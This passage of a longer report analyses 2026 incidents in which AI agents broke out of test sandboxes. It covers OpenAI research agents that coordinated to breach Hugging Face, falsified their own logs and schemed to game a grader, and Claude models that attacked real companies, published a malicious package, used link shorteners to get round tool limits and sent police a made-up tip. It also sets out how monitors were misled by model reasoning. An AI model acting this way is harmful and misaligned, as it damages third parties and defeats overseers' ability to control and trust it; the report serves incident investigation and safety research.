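None of this revealed who was responsible. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face correctly suspected that the attacker had built on software meant for security research. But it could not identify the model, and it mentioned only two possibilities: a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The main attacker was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing, and hardly anyone outside the company could have known it existed. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first in which an AI agent had driven a cyberattack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

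Hugging Face could not have identified the agents' operator by tracing the attack back to its source, because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and machines. They used Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also ran commands on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Tracing any of these would have led to another victim. A tag naming each agent's operator would not have helped much unless it stayed attached when the agent used someone else's account.

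After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders preserved the files in the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They made a routine request for Hugging Face to cancel these, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's shared service and the same Organization 1 account.

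These matches differ in strength. Stolen credentials circulate, so two unrelated intruders could hold the same ones, and OpenAI treated the credential match as showing only that a connection was possible. The hostname pointed to OpenAI but did not prove that its agents were responsible, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there would have left the same trace. The shared account is stronger evidence, since the agents had stored files there from 9 to 13 July, the same days as the attack. But the files were publicly accessible and the account's credentials had leaked online, so someone else could have used it.

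Only OpenAI could rule out an outside intruder, because only OpenAI had the transcripts of its agents using the account. The discovery required both these transcripts and Hugging Face's evidence of the harm, so it depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face and on Hugging Face answering in detail.

Some other victims were even less able to investigate than Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services, and that OpenAI had promised to notify the services' owners directly. An owner who had noticed nothing would first learn of the intrusion from OpenAI, the company responsible for it.

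### What the agents' records contained

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and a copy of the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but over 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began did. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

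The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how OpenAI would grade them. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

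Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the grader. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. A conspiracy of 700 people would probably have included an informant, but an operator cannot count on one among agents that share a model and a goal.

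Any agent could post on the board under any name, and at least 19 adopted digital signatures after one accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues could still tell which of the 1,200 agents had written almost any message by matching it to that agent's transcript. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's traffic. Without such records, Hugging Face could not tell which company had attacked it.

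### Logs that an agent can alter

In at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not human investigators, but a false entry still misleads any investigator who reads it.

Part of a transcript comes from the machine the agent works on, so an agent that gains control of that machine may also control what the transcript shows about its actions. In July, therefore, OpenAI did not have the fully tamper-proof record that observing an agent requires.

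OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a separate record, or if the two teams looked at different attempts. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, so they did not address the discrepancy. It matters for the next investigation because an outsider needs to know which copy of the record to ask for.

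The 7% figure is best read as a minimum, because the search that produced it missed at least one known case and could not have detected a perfect forgery. However, Wijk and colleagues argue that agents able to erase all evidence of tampering would probably have left some less successful attempts behind. They found only crude attempts, so they consider large-scale forgery unlikely but don't rule it out.

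An investigator can check a transcript against records the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's own logs were useful for this, just as the bank's statement would be more reliable than the invoice agent's list of what it had paid. The copy of the message board was less independent, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed.

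The agents' reasoning survived better because they made little effort to disguise it. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why they made so little effort. The agents may have assumed that the grader would ignore their reasoning. If so, future agents that expect people to read their reasoning might be more careful to disguise it.

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch it lying, but they cannot be sure they would have noticed a deliberate lie. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it played down an obviously deceptive action.

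### The records an investigation needs

A year before the attack, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a method for explaining incidents like this one. The method is adapted from safety fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to the final mistake. For agents, the chain has three parts. System factors are choices in training and design that make an incident more likely. Contextual factors are the circumstances of the particular run, including the task, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not assume that agents think as people do.

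The Hugging Face attack fits this scheme well. Among the system factors, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, and that models probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The context included impossible tasks, a shared service and, for some agents, enough computing budget to keep trying for days. The cognitive error was the mistaken conclusion about the grader. Each part suggests a different fix, and correcting only the grader's documentation would have left the system factors and the context in place.

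Investigators need evidence to test such explanations. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators include some of it in an incident report and keep the more sensitive parts to give to investigators on request. The table compares the evidence Ezell and colleagues call for with what was available after the attack.

| Kind of information | What Ezell and colleagues ask for | What OpenAI had | What was missing or unreliable |
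|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs, with times and identifiers | Long transcripts with full reasoning, and a copy of the message board | Times of individual actions, stretches lost when sandboxes reset, and the entries that agents falsified |
| System documentation and access | The exact model version, its training and recent changes, and access for rerunning the incident | Training records, which OpenAI reviewed itself | Outside access to the main model, and some details of its training and use that OpenAI withheld from publication |
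| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after | Stored data from the service before its rebuild, and a copy of the board from 20 July | Separate logins for agents before the rebuild, since many runs shared one credential |

The activity logs were the strongest of these records, but missing times made it hard to establish the order of events. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not recover when every action happened with the time and computing power available. They estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They had much less evidence from the earlier period because they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July.

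After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it also meant that Wijk and colleagues could not run the model again to see what changed its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure programmes, such as supervised access on a developer's premises, for incidents serious enough to justify them. Without such a programme, the evidence that training encouraged the behaviour comes only from OpenAI.

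The framework is also of little use to a victim who does not yet know whose agent caused the harm. It covers what developers and operators should hand over when an investigator asks, but Hugging Face did not know whom to ask until 20 July. OpenAI was also unusually well placed to explain the attack, because it had trained the model, set the task and stored the transcripts. If a customer had been running the agents, these records might have been split between two companies, or might not have existed. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. They accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies.

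### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

After the attack, OpenAI tested protections that its customers' agents normally have but the agents in July lacked. In preliminary experiments, it gave models the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, and measured how often they compromised systems outside their ExploitGym task. This setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its level under the simpler prompts researchers use. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" model, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on some of the runs involved in the attack. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

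A hundredfold reduction is large, but applied to the 700 attackers it would still leave about seven, and the attack shows how much a few agents can do when they share what they find. A single agent's message started the main board, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate for the auto-review model, which matters because staff who receive too many warnings may stop taking them seriously.

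OpenAI adds that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' outputs. This is weaker evidence, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. The filters would presumably also have flagged agents that were only doing their assigned tasks, so staff could not have used the flags to identify which agents had left the sandbox.

At the time of the attack, OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research tests. It says the version it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident, so the result does not show how well they would catch something unfamiliar.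 An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

### The new rules for stopping a run

To address this failure, OpenAI plans to change what staff have to do after an alert. The company is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given test at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers.

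Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule alone might not have changed the outcome, because someone who regards hacking as normal in a hacking test could dismiss the alert as false. OpenAI therefore plans to list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. A clear rule on communication between agents would have made the message board a reason to call in senior staff, whatever the test was about. OpenAI also intends to decide in advance which teams take part and who can pause a run, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

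Other measures are meant to make a repeat less likely. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, restricting their access to the internet and having its own models search for weaknesses. In training, it wants to penalise cheating more consistently and teach agents to be wary of instructions from other agents that they cannot verify. It has also promised thresholds at which worrying behaviour must lead it to change or halt a training run. In August, some of this was in place, but OpenAI was still developing the list of behaviours to escalate and the tools for halting tests. IANS reports that its experts still saw no answer to the question of which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

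Wijk and colleagues had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The only published account of the decision on 27 June is therefore a single sentence from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. These inquiries may reveal more, since the messages staff exchanged on 27 June could show whether they knew what the agents were doing and why they let the run continue.

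## How Anthropic searched for and explained four intrusions by Claude

When OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began checking whether its own agents had done anything similar. It found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests, in one case about seven months before anyone noticed. Hugging Face had known that it was under attack, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing. Anthropic had to find the intrusions in its old transcripts before it could ask why they had happened.

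### The four intrusions

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, similar to ExploitGym but with a fictional target to break into. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an outside company, Irregular, built all four test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes what each model did.

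Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter that firm's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

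An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched for another target and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognising the company's name.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. After the command for abandoning the task failed, the model broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

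### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first search began on 23 July, the same day Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified three of the incidents by 24 July. Three days later it contacted Irregular and the affected organisations.

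Some of these transcripts had existed for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains why nobody caught the intrusions earlier. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. If a company reviews one run in a hundred, it has a 99% chance of missing any particular run.

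The July search also missed a batch of relevant transcripts because Anthropic, to save time, had relied on an AI agent to find them. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained the Opus 4.6 intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

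Such searches are difficult because the misconduct is so rare. The July review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. That produces about 1,410 false alarms, so even if the reviewer also catches all six bad runs, only one flag in 236 is correct. In general, let b be the share of transcripts that are bad, r the share of bad transcripts that the reviewer flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

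share of flags that are correct = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is tiny, at least half the flags are correct only if f is about as small. The table applies this to the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, which included seven bad runs.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Time to check them at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | about 15,300 hours |
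| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | about 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | about 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | about 1.5 hours |

At the highest of these rates, checking the flags would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Anthropic gives no error rate for its search. People also make mistakes when they check flags, and Anthropic found that staff reviewing its training environments had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives.

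Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a false alarm reaches someone who can correct it, while a missed transcript stays among millions of harmless ones. If a search had a 90% chance of recognising each bad run, it would have about a 27% chance of missing at least one of the four incidents, since three were single runs and the Opus 4.7 incident comprised four. A spot check could still leave many misses undetected. If someone read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan set aside and found nothing, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of misconduct would still be about 3 in 10,000, or some 140,000 bad transcripts.

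The wider search found the known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. A search with a 50% chance of recognising each bad run would have found all four incidents only about 12% of the time. But Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The search also could not cover transcripts that nobody had included, which is why the July review missed the Opus 4.6 intrusion.

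### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told Claude that it was offline, and by Anthropic's account Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this account as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped on its own.

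By the end of August, Anthropic suspected the models of motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, it admitted that in July it had been too confident about what Claude believed, when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had pursued their task even when this could cause harm.

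Responsibility depends on which diagnosis is correct. If Mythos 5 was simply misinformed, the main fault was in the test's configuration and instructions, and a properly sealed sandbox would fix the problem. If the model ignored signs that it was doing real damage, its training was also at fault, and the same behaviour could appear wherever the sandbox fails.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. It classes a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. It also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results when researchers fed it defamatory articles about Anthropic, because it took the articles for an attempt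 to manipulate it and had been trained to ignore such attempts.

Because many motives can produce the same action, investigators derive a prediction from each possible motive and test it. In one experiment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to a software library, but the check found many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them. If the model was avoiding work, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it also knew that its developer would disapprove, it might have steered a reviewer away from the evidence, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they warned that the reviewer test could have come out negative for other reasons.

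### Reading the models' reasoning

Anthropic's investigators mainly read records of what the models had done and written. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a security check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it recognised that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It interpreted most later evidence to fit this conclusion. For example, when the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

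The investigators classified how Mythos 5 had described each new piece of evidence during the run. The model called the evidence a sign of the real internet in about 1% of cases, treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. The investigators then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during its task.

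The research model showed a smaller gap. It deliberated at length over whether the internet was real and ran tests to find out, but classified only 31% of the results as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw them out of context. Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website and the name matched.

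Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts. But even an intact transcript shows only what a model wrote and did, not what it believed.

### Questioning the models

To question a model, the investigators cut its transcript at a chosen point, inserted a message from a human and collected the model's replies. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of replies. By the time it published, that share was close to zero, although the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real. The model may have become less willing to question the simulation theory after acting on it for so long.

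When the investigators described the reply as a private note that operators would not read, the share of replies admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

The wording of a question can also influence the reply. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the investigators asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had none. It may have recognised its error, or it may have given the answer the question seemed to suggest. The invoice agent's manager would have the same difficulty interpreting its answers.

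### Rerunning edited transcripts

The investigators edited a transcript, had the model continue from that point many times, and measured how often it still took the harmful action. These reruns depend less on the model's own account of its actions.

In reruns, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them, about as often as without the new evidence. This is good evidence that the model did not continue because of its stated belief that it was in a simulation. It changed course only when a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet. In these reruns it never continued by the original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish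 the package instead.

The model's recent actions also strongly affected what it did next. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns came between the reminder and the action. An operator cannot assume that a rule given at the start of a ten-hour run will work as well at the end.

Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model accessed the company's systems in about 69% of reruns without that evidence and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

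The July account was reassuring about the research model because it had stopped after recognising a real company, but the reruns suggest that this may have been luck. Starting from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a two-thirds chance of stopping within 200. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth. The model stopped much more reliably when its instructions were changed to let it abandon an impossible task without penalty. It took that option in every rerun, soon after discovering that its target was gone.

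A rerun cannot recreate the original incident exactly. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, and the transcripts sometimes already contained harmful actions that the model being tested might simply have continued. Investigators also need enough records to do a rerun. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers keep the message history and copies of the files an agent was working on.

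### Looking inside the model

The investigators also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool translates activations into a written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the translated activations suggested that the environment was real. Internal signs of uncertainty were also slightly more common when the model called its environment simulated than in comparison text.

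These results hint at doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down, but the translation tool can invent content. The tool also described some replies to follow-up questions as "building a justification for continuing". That description might reflect a hidden motive or only the text itself, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls the evidence from activations weak and inconclusive on its own.

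Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reasonable view of how well researchers understand each method, but the reruns are better evidence of whether the stated belief caused the behaviour. No method established that Mythos 5 knew throughout that its targets were real, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. The case is therefore hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Anthropic also calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Negligence is easier to establish than intent because it depends on what the model failed to check.

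### Replication and the search for a cause

To find out whether other models would behave similarly, Anthropic built simulated tests. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Others were tasks outside cybersecurity that a model could not complete without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it. The models appear below roughly from oldest to newest.

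| Model | Hacking runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the hacking exercise, however, they took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the table shows steady progress only on the test of whether models leave the sandbox. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because another AI system was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

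The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The institute could not yet say whether Astra would attack targets it took to be real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model gets online, that shows the statement about its access is false, but the instruction still applies.

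None of the released Claude models in the tests attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that flawed training can produce such attacks, though Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5.

Anthropic did find one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. Staff found the other version more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later Anthropic experiment, a version with more of this kind of training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged 4.1. Medsker and Virmani worry that an inquiry will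 overlook this kind of human decision if it blames the system's autonomy.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have blocked all three but, as with OpenAI's, the test instructions triggered them before the models had done anything wrong. New monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

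A monitor that checks actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The monitor's instructions were to allow legitimate hacking exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one.

An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation and the activity as permitted. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

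Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only through reasoning in which the model wrote about the harm it was causing. It flagged none of the messages, tool calls or results. A developer could check each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raised an alarm. This would catch more misconduct but also produce more false alarms, which take up a lot of investigators' time when almost every transcript is harmless.

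### How reliable is the chain of thought?

A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had explained why a model's reasoning might be useful to a monitor. In today's standard designs, a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. For a sufficiently long chain of steps, it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but a monitor can rely on this less, because a model could stop doing so and still complete the task.

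Korbak and colleagues warned that a chain of thought might be incomplete, with only innocent-looking reasoning even on a hard task, and that the advantage could disappear as developers changed their training methods or model designs. The Mythos 5 case adds a different problem. The model's reasoning was readable and contained signs of trouble, but also an argument that misled the monitor.

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Anthropic discovered this spring that it had accidentally used the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to prevent this from happening again.

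OpenAI measures how informative a model's reasoning is by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. In others, they ask which method the model used, or whether it tried to cheat. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. The score combines the share of true cases the monitor identifies with the share of false ones it rejects, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

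By this measure, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When the two models wrote similar amounts, the difference narrowed but remained in some cases. In some coding tests, Astra described getting round a constraint as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, but in one test this was only because it hid confidential figures less skilfully.

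Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from working memory, because Astra could carry out more misconduct without a written plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and judged Astra better behaved overall than Sol.

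*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remained legible. The paper describes five conditions for monitoring. A model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be readable, and it must reflect what the model actually computed. A monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and do so better with the reasoning than without it. The last two conditions were not met in Mythos 5's intrusion, where access to the reasoning cut the offline monitor's detection rate from about 50% to 1%. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how much access to the reasoning improves detection, including in a test with biased reasoning. No developer they examined reported everything they ask for.

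Losing readable reasoning would harm investigations even if monitors could still detect misconduct. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a chain of thought from which a monitor could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour. Investigators would still need to know which questions to ask, and they usually get those questions from reading the reasoning. Without readable reasoning, Anthropic's staff might never have thought to test whether Mythos 5's talk of a simulation was influencing its actions.

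The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning made them easier to monitor in a range of settings, even when their monitorability had already declined. It is not yet clear how well this improvement holds up under further training or deliberate evasion. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, and says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not state that limit when it released Astra.

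## Claude's false police tip and the limits of human approval

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test with nobody at the keyboard. No monitor stopped it. The tip did little harm, but it raises the question of whether a person could have intervened before the model submitted it. Many companies rely on human approval to prevent such actions, but the evidence on how people carry out these approvals is discouraging.

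### The tip

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model had to open a page, think of something a visitor might do there, and do it. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch, but according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it left the name and contact fields blank.

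According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, so the model broke no rule unless a false witness statement counts as destructive. It did what the test asked, but on a page where the test's designers would not have wanted it to.

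The police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after the run. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip until then and had to look it up in the website's records. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic had not named the affected organisations, partly at their request. The public knows which department received the tip because the police issued a press release.

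### Other actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, classes the tip among sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. Fortune reports another such case, in which a model sent forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web-fetching tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency.

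Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip does not fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking the model. A better rule might have prevented the tip, but rules alone may not stop a model that works around restrictions.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four intrusions it had already disclosed, and says they had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip. But as Rijo points out, the company did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected, so outsiders cannot tell how often its agents do such things. Most of the cases came from the transcript review that began in July. The reviewers started with hacking tests and later turned to tests that allowed Claude to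 use the internet, which probably explains part of the police's long wait.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This safeguard is effective, but it limits the company's ability to grade Claude on real-world tasks, which is why it had allowed access. A business that hires an agent to book travel or pay suppliers can't adopt the same safeguard, because the agent needs internet access to do those jobs.

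### Where a person could have stepped in

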